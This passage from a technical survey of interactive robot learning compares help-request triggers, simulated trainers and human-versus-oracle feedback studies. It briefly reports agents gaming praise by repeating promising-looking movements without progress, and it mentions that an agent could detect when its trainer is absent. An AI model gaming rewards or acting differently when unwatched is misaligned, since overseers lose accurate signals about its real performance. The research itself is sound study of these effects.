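The result was clearer when a person helped a physical robot smooth and fold cloth. Over ten trials, LazyDAgger required 21 changes of control and 43 supervisor actions, while SafeDAgger required 53 changes and 34 actions. If each change of control counts as five supervisor actions (L = 5), the burden was 148 for LazyDAgger and 299 for SafeDAgger. The robot completed the task eight times with LazyDAgger and twice with SafeDAgger. It had stopped learning before these trials, so they show that longer help improved performance during the task,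 but not that it sped up learning.

With both methods, the robot asks for help when its action is likely to differ from the supervisor's, but such differences don't always matter. A gripper can take many paths through empty space, but a small error can ruin its grasp. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses novelty and risk as triggers instead. It measures novelty by training several policies on different samples of the supervisor's actions and checking how much their chosen actions differ. Risk is 1 minus the robot's estimated chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less. A familiar state can still be risky, as when a robot brings a fork close to someone's mouth.

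The supervisor sets a limit on how often the robot may ask. With a limit of 1%, the robot asks when either novelty or risk is higher than in 99% of the states it has visited. Novelty and risk have separate thresholds, so together they can trigger more requests than the limit allows. In a simulated task in which an arm placed a ring over a peg, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%, for a total of 1.94%, almost twice the limit.

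After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help. Removing either trigger reduced this to 49. The robot succeeded in 57 attempts after training with HG-DAgger, in which the supervisor watches constantly and decides when to step in. The robot may have done better with ThriftyDAgger partly because it had more of the supervisor's actions to copy. The supervisor performed about 44 actions per successful training attempt, compared with 20 under HG-DAgger.

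The burden formula also leaves out the effort of watching. With HG-DAgger, the supervisor had to watch about 97 robot actions in each of these attempts. If watching an action takes about a quarter of the effort of performing one, the two methods require the same effort even when switching control takes none.

### Many robots and few people

When a few people supervise many robots, helping one robot means that others have to wait. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, measure how well a group of robots uses its supervisors by the return on human effort. For N robots and M people, it is the average value of:

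(M ÷ N) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

Suppose 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 500 tasks, each worth 1, and receive 20 units of help. The return is (10 ÷ 100) × 500 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 2.4. If they complete the same number of tasks with 10 units of help, the return rises to about 4.5.

Their best method sends supervisors first to robots that are stuck and need a reset, then to robots that are uncertain, and then to those at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training, though, it leaves stuck robots idle so that supervisors can demonstrate the task instead of repeatedly resetting robots that will soon fail again.

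In simulations with 100 robots and ten programmed supervisors, this method achieved the highest return in all three tasks, up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. The advantage was smaller when a robot hand had to turn a cube. That task was too hard for the robots to learn in the time available, and every reset gave them another chance to drop the cube.

With four physical arms and two people, the advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is less useful with human supervisors. A person may push a block in either of two equally good directions, and a robot that has learned from both choices will appear uncertain and may ask for help it doesn't need. An experiment with a simulated supervisor would miss this problem, because a programmed supervisor always chooses the same action in the same state.

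The method also assumes that people can move between robots instantly and always know what each one is doing, so it leaves out the switching time that LazyDAgger was designed to reduce. But it sets a minimum length for each intervention, which limits how often people switch.

### Person, agent or both?

The most direct comparison of human and robot timing is a user study in *ThriftyDAgger*. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots that placed rings over pegs. When the robots decided when to ask for help, participants played a card-matching game between requests. With HG-DAgger, participants had no game and just watched the robots, stepping in when they saw fit.

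| Method | Who chose the moment | Tasks completed | Interventions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 5.1 | 10.6 | No game |

People who gave the robots their full attention achieved little more than half as much as those who played a game until ThriftyDAgger asked for help. Hoque and colleagues think that participants struggled to watch three robots at once. But asking at the wrong times can be worse than letting people decide when to step in. SafeDAgger's frequent requests disrupted the game, and its robots completed the fewest tasks.

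In Pac-Man, by contrast, a teacher that watched everything chose better moments than the student did. That teacher was a program with no fatigue, no other tasks and access to the value of every action. The closest human equivalent is an expert who supervises one robot for a short session. When people have other work or several robots to watch, the evidence favours letting the agent ask.

An agent can't ask about a mistake that it doesn't recognise. LazyDAgger failed twice in the cloth-folding trials, both times because the robot did not request help although its actions differed greatly from what the supervisor would have done. If the cup robot has learned that flinging cups into the correct bin is fine, its estimates of uncertainty and risk of failure will both be low, so it will never ask whether the owner minds. Sharing the decision as Amir and colleagues did would not solve this, because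 their teacher looked only when the student asked.

An agent that can ask for help should therefore also let people interrupt it. Coding agents such as Claude Code already do both, and experienced users rely more on interrupting. This seems to contradict the robot studies, but the answers to many of the agent's requests provide little information. If users approve 97% of requests, each answer provides only about 0.2 bits on average, so users who have learned this have good reason to prefer deciding for themselves when to step in.

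## How is a simulated trainer built?

Many experiments on when to ask for help used a program as the trainer. The simplest program is an oracle. Researchers make it more like a person by adding random errors and silences, and then known human habits. Some researchers instead train a network to copy real people's feedback.

### Where an oracle gets its answers

An oracle based on the task's true reward and one based on a solved policy can give different feedback on the same action. Suppose the cup-sorting robot carries a red cup to the left. The coded reward for that step is 0, so an oracle that returns only this reward gives no praise. An oracle that compares the action with a solved policy returns "good", because the policy would also have moved left. An agent that uses only immediate feedback could learn from the second oracle but would struggle with the first.

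For some tasks, a simulated trainer needs only one rule. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock between two hills to build up momentum, Bignold and colleagues used an oracle that agrees whenever the car accelerates in the direction it is already moving. For harder tasks, researchers can train an agent until it performs well and then use it as the trainer, as Torrey and Taylor did for Pac-Man.

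### Building a noisy oracle by hand

A noisy oracle starts with the right answer and then sometimes withholds, reverses or delays it. Take the Mountain Car rule and add these settings:

- The trainer watches 80% of the car's actions.
- It reacts to 60% of the actions it sees.
- Its reactions are correct 90% of the time.
- A reaction arrives one action late with probability 0.7, and otherwise two actions late.
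- The trainer leaves for good after 500 actions.

For each action, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the first four settings. If the number is below the setting, the trainer is watching, reacts, is correct, or is only one action late. Here is how six actions might turn out:

| Action | Car moves | Car pushes | Right answer | Watching? (0.8) | Reacts? (0.6) | Correct? (0.9) | Feedback | Arrives after |
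|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Good | 0.35, yes | 0.20, yes | 0.44, yes | "Good" | Action 2 |
| 2 | Right | Left | Bad | 0.61, yes | 0.82, no | | None | |
| 3 | Right | Right | Good | 0.12, yes | 0.41, yes | 0.95, no | "Bad" | Action 4 |
| 4 | Left | Left | Good | 0.91, no | | | None | |
| 5 | Left | Right | Bad | 0.27, yes | 0.45, yes | 0.53, yes | "Bad" | Action 7 |
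| 6 | Left | Left | Good | 0.70, yes | 0.33, yes | 0.17, yes | "Good" | Action 7 |

An agent that ignored the delay would apply the first signal, "good", to the mistaken action 2 and the second, "bad", to the correct action 4. The last two signals arrive together, so the agent would apply both to action 7 and they would cancel out.

On average, this trainer sends 500 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 240 signals before leaving, 24 of them wrong. The simulated trainer in *DQN-TAMER* works in much the same way.

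If the simulation draws a new random number for every action, the trainer's absences are scattered, whereas a person who leaves the room misses many actions in a row. To make absences longer, the simulation can give a watching trainer a 2% chance of looking away at each action and an absent one an 8% chance of looking back. The trainer still watches 80% of the time and gives about the same number of signals, but an absence lasts 12.5 actions on average. An agent that tries to work out whether anyone is watching could detect these longer absences, but it would have almost nothing to detect if they were scattered.

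### Testing a range of trainers

The settings above are guesses. Bignold and colleagues propose testing a range of values, so that researchers don't have to know in advance how accurate or attentive their users will be. They list seven characteristics of human trainers and suggest a way to simulate each one.

| Characteristic | Meaning | How to simulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the advice is right | Give the wrong answer with a set probability |
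| Availability | How often the trainer can respond | Skip feedback with a set probability |
| Latency | How late the response arrives | Delay feedback with a set probability |
| Reward bias | A preference for praise or criticism | Make one of them more likely |
| Knowledge level | How much of the task the trainer understands | Give advice only in some states |
| Cognitive bias | Preconceptions about the task or the agent | Use a partly trained agent as the trainer |
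| Concept drift | The trainer and the agent come to pursue different goals | Change the relative importance of several goals during training |

The method has three phases. The researcher first builds the simulated trainer, using fixed rules, random variation or frequencies observed in real users. For example, if real users chose one response in 40% of cases, the trainer does too. The researcher then builds the agent and decides how it interprets advice and whether it stores the advice or uses it only once. Finally, the researcher runs the experiments, resetting the trainer after each run and changing its characteristics between sets of runs.

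Bignold and colleagues also adopt three principles from research on spoken dialogue systems. A simulated trainer should do only what the intended user would do, be able to do everything that user might do, and sometimes depart from average behaviour. The hand-built trainer above does not meet the second principle because it can only judge past actions, while the people who taught Sophie, the kitchen robot, also used rewards to hint at the next action.

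A demonstration of the method used 36 simulated trainers for Mountain Car, one for each combination of accuracy and availability at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Each trainer was run 100 times. The agent added 1 to its reward when the trainer agreed with an action and subtracted 1 when it disagreed. A small amount of accurate feedback sped up learning considerably, and further feedback helped less and less.

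The largest drop in performance came when accuracy fell to 40%. If a is the trainer's accuracy, the average signal for a right action is a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1. The average is +0.2 at 60% accuracy and −0.2 at 40%, so below 50% the trainer punishes right actions more often than it rewards them.

A researcher who later measures a real trainer's accuracy and availability could look up the expected result in such a grid. But the program's errors are random and partly cancel out over many signals, while a person may repeat the same error. Two trainers with 80% accuracy could therefore have very different effects.

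*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same approach for trainers who give general rules instead of judging single actions. The simulated trainer starts with a complete set of correct rules, and the researchers then lower its accuracy, availability and knowledge level. A real trainer has to come up with rules during training.

### Adding human habits

The hand-built trainer is equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions. A behavioural model makes the trainer's responses depend on what the agent did, in ways that researchers have observed in people. For example, many of the dog trainers that Loftin and colleagues studied rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones. To reproduce this habit, we can raise the chance of reacting to 80% after right actions and lower it to 20% after wrong ones.

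With the same random numbers, the trainer still reacts to actions 1, 3 and 6, but no longer to action 5, because 0.45 is above 0.2. The agent now receives only one "bad", the mistaken one for action 3.

The order of the draws now matters too. The table treats the error at action 3 as a slip of the finger, made after the trainer has decided to react. In the model by Loftin and colleagues, the trainer misjudges the action first and then decides whether to react. That trainer would have mistaken action 3 for a wrong one and stayed silent, since 0.41 is also above 0.2.

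Researchers can add other habits in the same way. To simulate a trainer whose standards rise as the agent improves, the program can compare each action with the agent's recent average instead of a fixed rule. In 2026, Teegavarapu and colleagues modeled a trainer that steps in when progress stalls. Each added habit needs at least one more setting, and it is hard to know beforehand which habits will affect the results. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* called for more studies of which features distinguish human feedback from an oracle's.

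### Simulated teachers that compare clips

In preference learning, the simulated trainer chooses between two clips of the agent's behaviour. Early studies usually tested algorithms with an oracle that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard set of imperfect trainers. Each differs from the oracle in one respect, so researchers can measure the effect of that difference alone.

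The program first scores each clip by adding up the true rewards, r, of its H steps:

S = γ^(H−1)·r₁ + γ^(H−2)·r₂ + … + r_H

Here γ reduces the weight of the early steps in the clip, unlike the usual discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The probability of choosing the first clip is then:

P(first clip) = e^(βS₁) ÷ (e^(βS₁) + e^(βS₂))

The constant β sets how reliably the program chooses the better clip. If the clips score 3 and 2, the program picks the better one 50% of the time when β = 0, 73% when β = 1 and 95% when β = 3. The percentage approaches 100% as β grows.

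| Simulated teacher | How it differs from a perfect judge | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | It doesn't | Unlimited β, γ = 1 |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random using the formula, and errs more when the scores are close | β = 1 |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | γ = 0.9 |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips are poor | Both scores below a threshold |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the clips are about equally good | Difference in scores below a threshold |
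| Mistake | Gives the opposite answer by accident | 10% of answers |

The myopic teacher gives recent steps much more weight than earlier ones. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps get about two thirds of the total weight, and the first step gets 0.6% as much as the last.

The threshold for skips and ties is a tenth of the agent's current average reward per clip. If the agent earns 800 in an attempt of 1,000 steps, it averages 40 per 50-step clip, so the threshold is 4. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so these two teachers have a simple form of rising standards.

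The stochastic teacher is wrong more often when the two clips have similar scores. With β = 1, it is wrong 27% of the time when the scores differ by 1 and less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. The Mistake teacher is wrong 10% of the time, even when one clip is obviously better.

### How much each departure hurt

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on four simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms often did badly with the teachers that gave wrong answers. Ties and skips did much less harm. On the hard task of walking on four legs, they led to better results than the oracle's answers, possibly because the oracle always picks a winner, so the agent learns a firm preference even between clips that are almost equally good.

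*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for PEBBLE, the stronger of the two algorithms, with most of the same teachers. The first two tasks in the table below use a reward score, and the last two the success rate.

| Simulated teacher | Walking on two legs | Walking on four legs | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
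| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistake, 10% | 749 | | 93% | |
| Mistake, 30% | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

In two-legged walking, a short memory lowered the score by 13%, and a 10% mistake rate lowered it by 15%. Raising the mistake rate to 30% cut the score by half, even though the agent received twice as many answers as it did at 10%. The hammering results varied so much between runs that the differences among the first four rows mean little.

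Lee and colleagues used only simulated teachers, and their 10% mistake rate looks low. Cheng and colleagues had five students with no knowledge of robotics train a simulated robot to do backflips by giving 100 answers each. The students disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward almost 40% of the time.

Some of those disagreements may reflect what the reward left out rather than mistakes by the students. Cheng and colleagues also caution that B-Pref may make different kinds of errors than people do. A program that reverses answers at random can disagree with the reward as often as people do, but it can't match which clips they disagree about.

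Researchers also use these teachers to choose between designs. Lee and colleagues found that in four-legged walking, PEBBLE learned more when the teacher compared the pairs of clips for which PEBBLE's predictions were least certain, although the Equal teacher called more of those pairs ties. Unlike a program, a person might get bored comparing nearly identical clips and start to answer carelessly, which would reduce the benefit.

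### Simulated teachers in 2026

Researchers still use B-Pref's teachers, often in adapted forms. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) taught simulated robots a range of behaviours, such as running and backflips. Their simulated trainer labels each clip with a behaviour or marks it as irrelevant. It uses the true rewards to score the clip from 0 to 1 for each behaviour, then applies the highest-scoring behaviour's label with a probability equal to that score. For example, a clip with a top score of 0.7 for running is labelled "running" 70% of the time and "irrelevant" 30%.

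They then tested trainers that made mistakes, trainers that gave less weight to the end of a clip ("myopic"), and trainers that gave less weight to its beginning ("amnesic"). B-Pref uses "myopic" differently. All three flaws made the results worse. Mistakes in 10% of labels did only slight damage, but mistakes in more than half of them severely reduced the quality of the behaviours. Further training with a coded reward still improved those behaviours. The myopic and amnesic trainers had similar effects, perhaps because the clips were only 25 steps long.

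Hussonnois and colleagues also spent about 20 minutes labelling 400 clips from a simple navigation task themselves. Their labels differed from the simulated trainer's 30% of the time. Some of this was random variation, but the simulated trainer also rejected paths that ended just outside the target area, which the researchers considered good enough. Making the simulated trainer more or less accurate would not remove the disagreement over these paths, because its standard for a correct path was too strict.

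People can also disagree without being mistaken, because they want different things. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 users, each with their own weights for three qualities of movement. A user answers "good" if the weighted average of the robot's scores is above 0.5. Suppose a walking robot scores 0.7 for stability, 0.3 for saving energy and 0.4 for a regular gait. A user with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives it 0.56 and answers "good", while another with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 gives it 0.40 and answers "bad".

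Kim and colleagues then added errors adapted from B-Pref, which changed 16% or 28% of the answers. Their method, which groups users with similar tastes, kept most of its advantage. They left tests with real people's preferences for future work.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simulated teacher whose probability of making a mistake, N, depends on which two clips it is comparing. If an oracle would choose the first clip with probability p, this teacher chooses it with probability p(1 − N) + (1 − p)N. N can be larger when the clips look alike or when an important detail is hard to see. People also make more mistakes in these cases, which B-Pref's fixed error rate doesn't capture.

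### Training a copy of the trainer

A neural network can learn from a person's recorded feedback without anyone writing down that person's habits. In GUIDE, 50 trainers rated agents continuously by moving a mouse over a scale, and Zhang and colleagues trained a network for each session. For a state s and an action a, the network learned to predict the trainer's rating, f, by reducing the difference between f and its prediction, Ĥ(s,a). The researchers held back one in five of the agent's attempts to check that the network was not just memorising the ratings.

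Each person trained an agent for ten minutes while the network learned from their ratings. The network then replaced the person for another ten minutes. At each step, the agent added the rating, real or predicted, to the game's own reward.

In the two maze games, GUIDE agents had success rates up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm without a trainer, and they matched its performance in half the training time. In bowling, the difference was small. None of the participants had experience with the games or the algorithms. The 15 who did best on cognitive tests trained better agents than the group as a whole.

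These results do not show how much the copy contributed, because the agents also had the game's reward during the second ten minutes and would probably have made some of their later progress without the copy. Zhang and colleagues checked the network by plotting its predictions for attempts it had not trained on. They considered the predictions sensible, but a plot can't show whether an agent learns as much from the copy as from the person.

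A copy can pick up preferences that the coded reward leaves out, such as a trainer's dislike of flung cups.

But GUIDE's copy takes only the agent's situation and action as input, not how well the agent has been doing, how long training has lasted or how tired the trainer has become. Suppose a trainer rates a clumsy grasp +0.5 when the robot is a beginner and −0.3 once it has improved. If the recording contains equal numbers of both ratings, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, +0.1. The copy would keep giving clumsy grasps a mildly positive rating after the person had started rating them negatively. Adding the agent's recent scores as an input might correct this, but would not make the copy reliable in situations the trainer never rated.

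A simulated trainer built to continue one agent's training lacks some features needed to test other algorithms. GUIDE's network, for example, gives a rating at every step without delay. To study sparse or late feedback with it, a researcher would also have to model when people respond. *MIMESIS* (2026) extends the idea of learned simulators to the users of interactive language-model agents.

### What each kind requires

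An oracle requires a known reward or at least part of a solution to the task. Bignold and colleagues note that a partial solution limits which characteristics a researcher can test. A noisy oracle has the same requirement, because the program needs the right answer before it can reverse or withhold it, and it also needs realistic noise settings. A behavioural model needs evidence about human habits, ideally from people doing a similar task.

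A learned model needs neither a known reward nor a solution, but it does need recordings of people giving feedback, and collecting those takes some of the human time the model is meant to save. GUIDE used ten minutes of a person's attention for each agent before the model replaced that person. Reusing one model for many training runs would reduce the human time needed per run. However, a new algorithm may lead the agent into situations missing from the recordings, and the researcher would then need people to judge them.

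## Do simulated trainers lead to the same conclusions as real people?

Researchers can compare a simulated trainer with real ones in four ways.

| Test | What has to match | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The moments when the trainer reacts or takes over | How many predicted reactions happen, and how many real ones the program predicts |
| Content | What the trainer says or does at those moments | How often both give the same answer about the same behaviour |
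| Learning | How fast and how well the agent learns | The agent's scores with each trainer |
| Ranking | The order in which competing algorithms finish | Ranking agreement |

A simulated trainer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose that with real trainers, cup-sorting robots learn to sort 60% of cups correctly using algorithm A and 50% using algorithm B. With an oracle, they sort 90% and 80% correctly. The oracle fails the learning test because it overstates both results by 30 points, but it ranks the algorithms correctly. A more realistic simulated trainer gives 54% and 56%. Both figures are within 6 points of the results with real trainers, but they wrongly rank B above A.

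Realistic timing doesn't guarantee realistic learning either. A program might take over at the same moments a person would but then steer perfectly, giving the robot better examples to learn from than a person would. A program with poor timing can still produce the correct ranking of algorithms if its timing reduces the performance of all of them equally.

A common measure of ranking agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

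ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of algorithms and d is the difference between an algorithm's positions in the two rankings. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. With six algorithms, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12 ÷ 210, or about 0.94. The measure ignores the size of the gaps between algorithms, so swapping two nearly equal neighbours lowers it as much as swapping two very different ones.

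### When the oracle and the score share a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents from choices between pairs of short clips. The agents never saw the task's reward. In some runs, people chose the better clip, and in others an oracle picked the clip with the higher reward. The researchers then scored every agent by that reward.

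Scoring an agent by the same coded reward that the oracle uses is a fair test of whether an algorithm can recover a hidden reward from comparisons. It is circular as evidence that agents learn what people want, because the same reward determines both the oracle's choices and the score. For example, an oracle based on the cup robot's coded reward will choose clips in which the robot flings cups quickly, and the robot trained on those choices will score highly. A person who prefers gentle handling may train a slower robot, which will score lower even though it does what its trainer wanted.

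*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) separates the possible causes of a low score. When the labels come from an oracle based on the game's score, either the learned reward doesn't fit the labels or the agent fails to maximise that reward. When the labels come from people, the cause may also be that they make mistakes or have goals that differ from the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, people penalised dying, although the game deducts no points for it.

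One way to avoid this circularity is to have people judge the finished agents. For *Preference Transformer* (2023), evaluators compared pairs of agents in four maze tasks without knowing which method had trained each one. They preferred agents trained with the paper's method. However, the evaluators were the researchers themselves, who had also supplied the training labels, so the result may not hold for other people.

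### When do people take over from a robot?

The most detailed comparison of real and simulated interventions is the *Q-OIL* study by Teegavarapu and colleagues. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm in three manipulation tasks. They watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs contained about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps.

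The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task until it could solve the task, then used its value estimates to judge each moment. For every participant and in every task, the robot had made less recent progress before takeovers than at other times. Progress was measured as the value of the current state minus the value of the state several steps earlier. Compared with the best available action, the robot's choice was about as good just before takeovers as at other times, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions.

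The researchers also measured how good people's corrections were. In these tasks, the only reward comes on success, so a state's value depends on how many steps away success is. This allowed them to convert values into steps and compute:

suboptimality = steps to the goal after this action ÷ steps to the goal after the best action

The reference policy scores 1 by definition. Actions averaged 3.16 during takeovers and 1.91 when people demonstrated the whole task. In 83% of takeovers, the robot moved towards the goal more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30% it ended up further away.

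These figures may exaggerate how poor the corrections were. An action that wastes five steps doubles the remaining time when success is five steps away, but adds only 10% when it is 50 steps away. If takeovers tended to happen closer to the goal than the average moment in a demonstration, equally clumsy corrections would produce a higher ratio. People also sometimes chose a different approach from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side. The reference policy may have had little training on that approach and therefore undervalued it.

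### A simulated trainer based on progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding about timing into a simple model:

P(takeover) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

The model takes over with probability α when recent progress falls below a threshold, δ, and with probability β otherwise. The researchers chose the window, k, and threshold that best predicted real takeovers, which were nine steps and −0.158. They used the same values for every person and task.

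Because the threshold is negative, the value has to fall to trigger the model's higher probability of stepping in. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a robot 22 steps from success is in a state worth about 0.80. A fall of 0.158 lowers the value to about 0.64, or 44 steps from success, so the robot would have to double its distance from success within nine steps. A robot that stood still would not trigger the higher probability, although the researchers describe people as stepping in when progress stalls.

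They then tested the model on human data they had not used to fit it. In the table below, precision is the share of predicted takeovers that were real, and recall is the share of real takeovers the model predicted.

| Model of when people take over | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Poor recent progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| A single bad action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |

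The progress model did best, but its predictions were still poor. Out of 1,000 moments, about 84 were real takeovers. The model flagged about 290, of which 51 were real takeovers and 239 were false alarms. It would be a bad choice for predicting when a particular person is about to take over.

It did much better at ranking algorithms. Four people supervised six learning algorithms on two of the tasks, for 48 runs in total. The researchers then repeated the comparison with three simulated trainers that differed only in when they took over. All three made their corrections with a partly trained policy that succeeded 50–70% of the time. Only the progress model ranked the six algorithms in the same order as the real trainers had (ρ = 1.0).

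The differences would have affected a researcher's choice of algorithm. The model based on bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, which copies the person's corrections. Random takeovers favoured an algorithm that mixes the person's actions with the robot's own experience, but this algorithm failed to learn from real trainers in the time available. The researchers' own method, Q-OIL, gave the best results with real trainers. It gives the robot a small bonus for steps under human control, which encourages it to explore where people lead it without requiring it to copy them exactly.

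### How strong is the perfect ranking?

This result is worth taking seriously. Six algorithms can be ordered in 720 ways, so a random guess would almost never match. The researchers also fitted the model to the timing of takeovers rather than to the ranking, and the takeovers came from people supervising only one algorithm.

However, the human ranking is uncertain because each algorithm had only eight runs with real trainers. Suppose two algorithms would succeed 70% and 60% of the time on average, and single runs typically vary by 20 points. With eight runs each, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2 ÷ 8), or 10 points, so the worse algorithm would come out ahead about one time in six. Two of the six algorithms failed to learn with real trainers, and their order at the bottom may be largely due to chance. A perfect match with this ranking is therefore partly luck. *Accelerating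 the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) gives the risk of chance results in small human studies as one reason for using an oracle instead.

The finding about progress may also partly reflect the participants' understanding that they should take over when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which they apparently had. People asked to prevent damage might instead react to a single dangerous movement, long before progress suffers. In the earlier Tetris experiments, a small change in the instructions seems to have altered how often people gave feedback.

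The quality of the corrections mattered as well as timing. When the researchers varied it in simulation, most algorithms learned well from perfect corrections, and copying those corrections was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest corrections. A simulated trainer with realistic timing but perfect corrections would therefore have hidden much of the difference between the algorithms.

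The model also needs the value of every state, which the researchers could calculate only because they had already solved the tasks. An unsolved task would require another measure of progress, such as the distance to a goal, that worsens when a person would think things were going wrong.

### Ratings that disagree with the reward

People's feedback can differ from a simulated trainer's without much effect on learning. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduced R4, an algorithm that learns from clips a trainer has sorted into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". At each training step, R4 takes one clip from every class and ranks the clips by the total reward it predicts for them. It then adjusts its predictions to reduce the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating.

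In the simulated version, a program rated each clip by its true total reward, so clips with similar rewards received similar ratings. Eight people also rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged hopping robot, or both. They chose their own scales, which had 4 to 12 classes. They often gave different ratings to clips with almost the same reward, and some people used a class for only one clip.

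The simulated ratings therefore failed the content test but nearly passed the learning test. On the reaching task, R4 learned only slightly less well from human ratings than from simulated ones. The researchers don't report this comparison for the hopping robot.

Their analysis of noisy ratings suggests why the loss was small. If c is the rating a clip happens to receive, μ is its average rating and R is the rank that R4 predicts, the expected squared error is:

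(R − μ)² + variance of c

Only the first part depends on the prediction, so R4 learns the average rating. Suppose one kind of clip receives ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and a better kind receives 2, 3 and 4. The ratings overlap, but their averages, 2 and 3, are in the right order. With enough ratings, random disagreement cancels out, but consistent disagreement does not, such as when a trainer always rates fast, successful movements below slow failures.

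The study's instructions made participants less likely to disagree consistently with the reward. Participants read that slow, controlled movements were better than fast, unstable ones, and that the best reaching clips kept the arm near the target throughout. For the hopping robot, they received a ranking from falling over immediately to several hops in a row. Trainers with less guidance might have goals that differ more from the reward. Because Kharyal and colleagues scored the agents by that reward, the scores would then drop even if R4 had learned the trainers' goals well.

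R4 also beat an older rating-based algorithm with both simulated and human ratings. With human ratings, R4's final reward was 1,410 on the hopping task, compared with 724 for the older algorithm, and −28 on the reaching task, compared with −45. This is much weaker evidence that the rankings agree than the match between six algorithms, because two algorithms would fall in the same order half the time by chance.

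Human trainers can also be harder to learn from because they are less consistent. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), simulated participants had more extreme and more consistent styles than people did, which made the simulated participants' preferences easier to infer.

### Do agents learn as much from human labels?

Most direct comparisons use preferences between clips, because researchers can easily replace a person's choice with an oracle's. The results depend heavily on the task.

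Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human labels for simulated robot tasks. Depending on the task, these labels ranged from half as efficient as an oracle's labels to equally efficient. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels worked better than the oracle's, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels usually worked about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse. They often worked about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels.

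Two games were exceptions. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent did better than one trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm on the true reward. Each human result comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

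The 2018 Atari study found that this habit of rewarding partial progress can also do harm. Across nine games, human labels gave better results than oracle labels in one, similar results in most, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. People preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. The agent then learned to repeat those movements without making progress, like the virtual dogs that stayed outside the house to collect praise.

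*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, using about 100 paid workers with no experience of reinforcement learning. In five Atari games, agents trained on the workers' labels scored higher on average than agents trained on labels from an oracle. The difference was large in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and fairly large in Q*bert, but in the other three games it was smaller than the variation between runs. In three driving tasks, agents trained on the workers' labels succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 63% for agents trained on the oracle's labels and 70% for agents trained on a carefully designed reward.

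Human labels hurt performance in Breakout in 2018 but helped in 2024. One possible reason is that Yuan's agents learned from fixed recordings of play, so they couldn't find new ways to exploit a flaw in the learned reward. The workers also saw five example answers with explanations, and the researchers discarded labels from anyone who did badly on a set of clips that experts had judged. In one driving task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%. The study shows what carefully selected human labels can do, but it is weaker evidence about labels from an ordinary user who is distracted or has different aims.

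An oracle's result can overstate how well an agent would perform with human trainers when people make mistakes or reward the wrong kind of progress. It can also understate that performance when people notice something useful that the reward doesn't measure, so it is not an upper limit on what people can achieve.

### Do human labels change the ranking?

*Preference Transformer* compares three ways of learning a reward from the same clips, labeled once by humans and once by an oracle. Both sets of labels ranked the methods in the same order in ant-robot mazes and robot-arm tasks, but not in walking and hopping tasks. There, an LSTM (a type of neural network) came first with the oracle's labels, averaging 86 to the Preference Transformer's 80. With human labels, the Preference Transformer came first with 84, and the LSTM averaged 71.

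The oracle missed things that people could see. In one pair of maze clips, it preferred the ant closer to the goal, although that ant had flipped onto its back. The paper warns that tests with such an oracle can be misleading. However, scores on the hopping tasks varied widely between runs, so the change in order could partly be due to chance.
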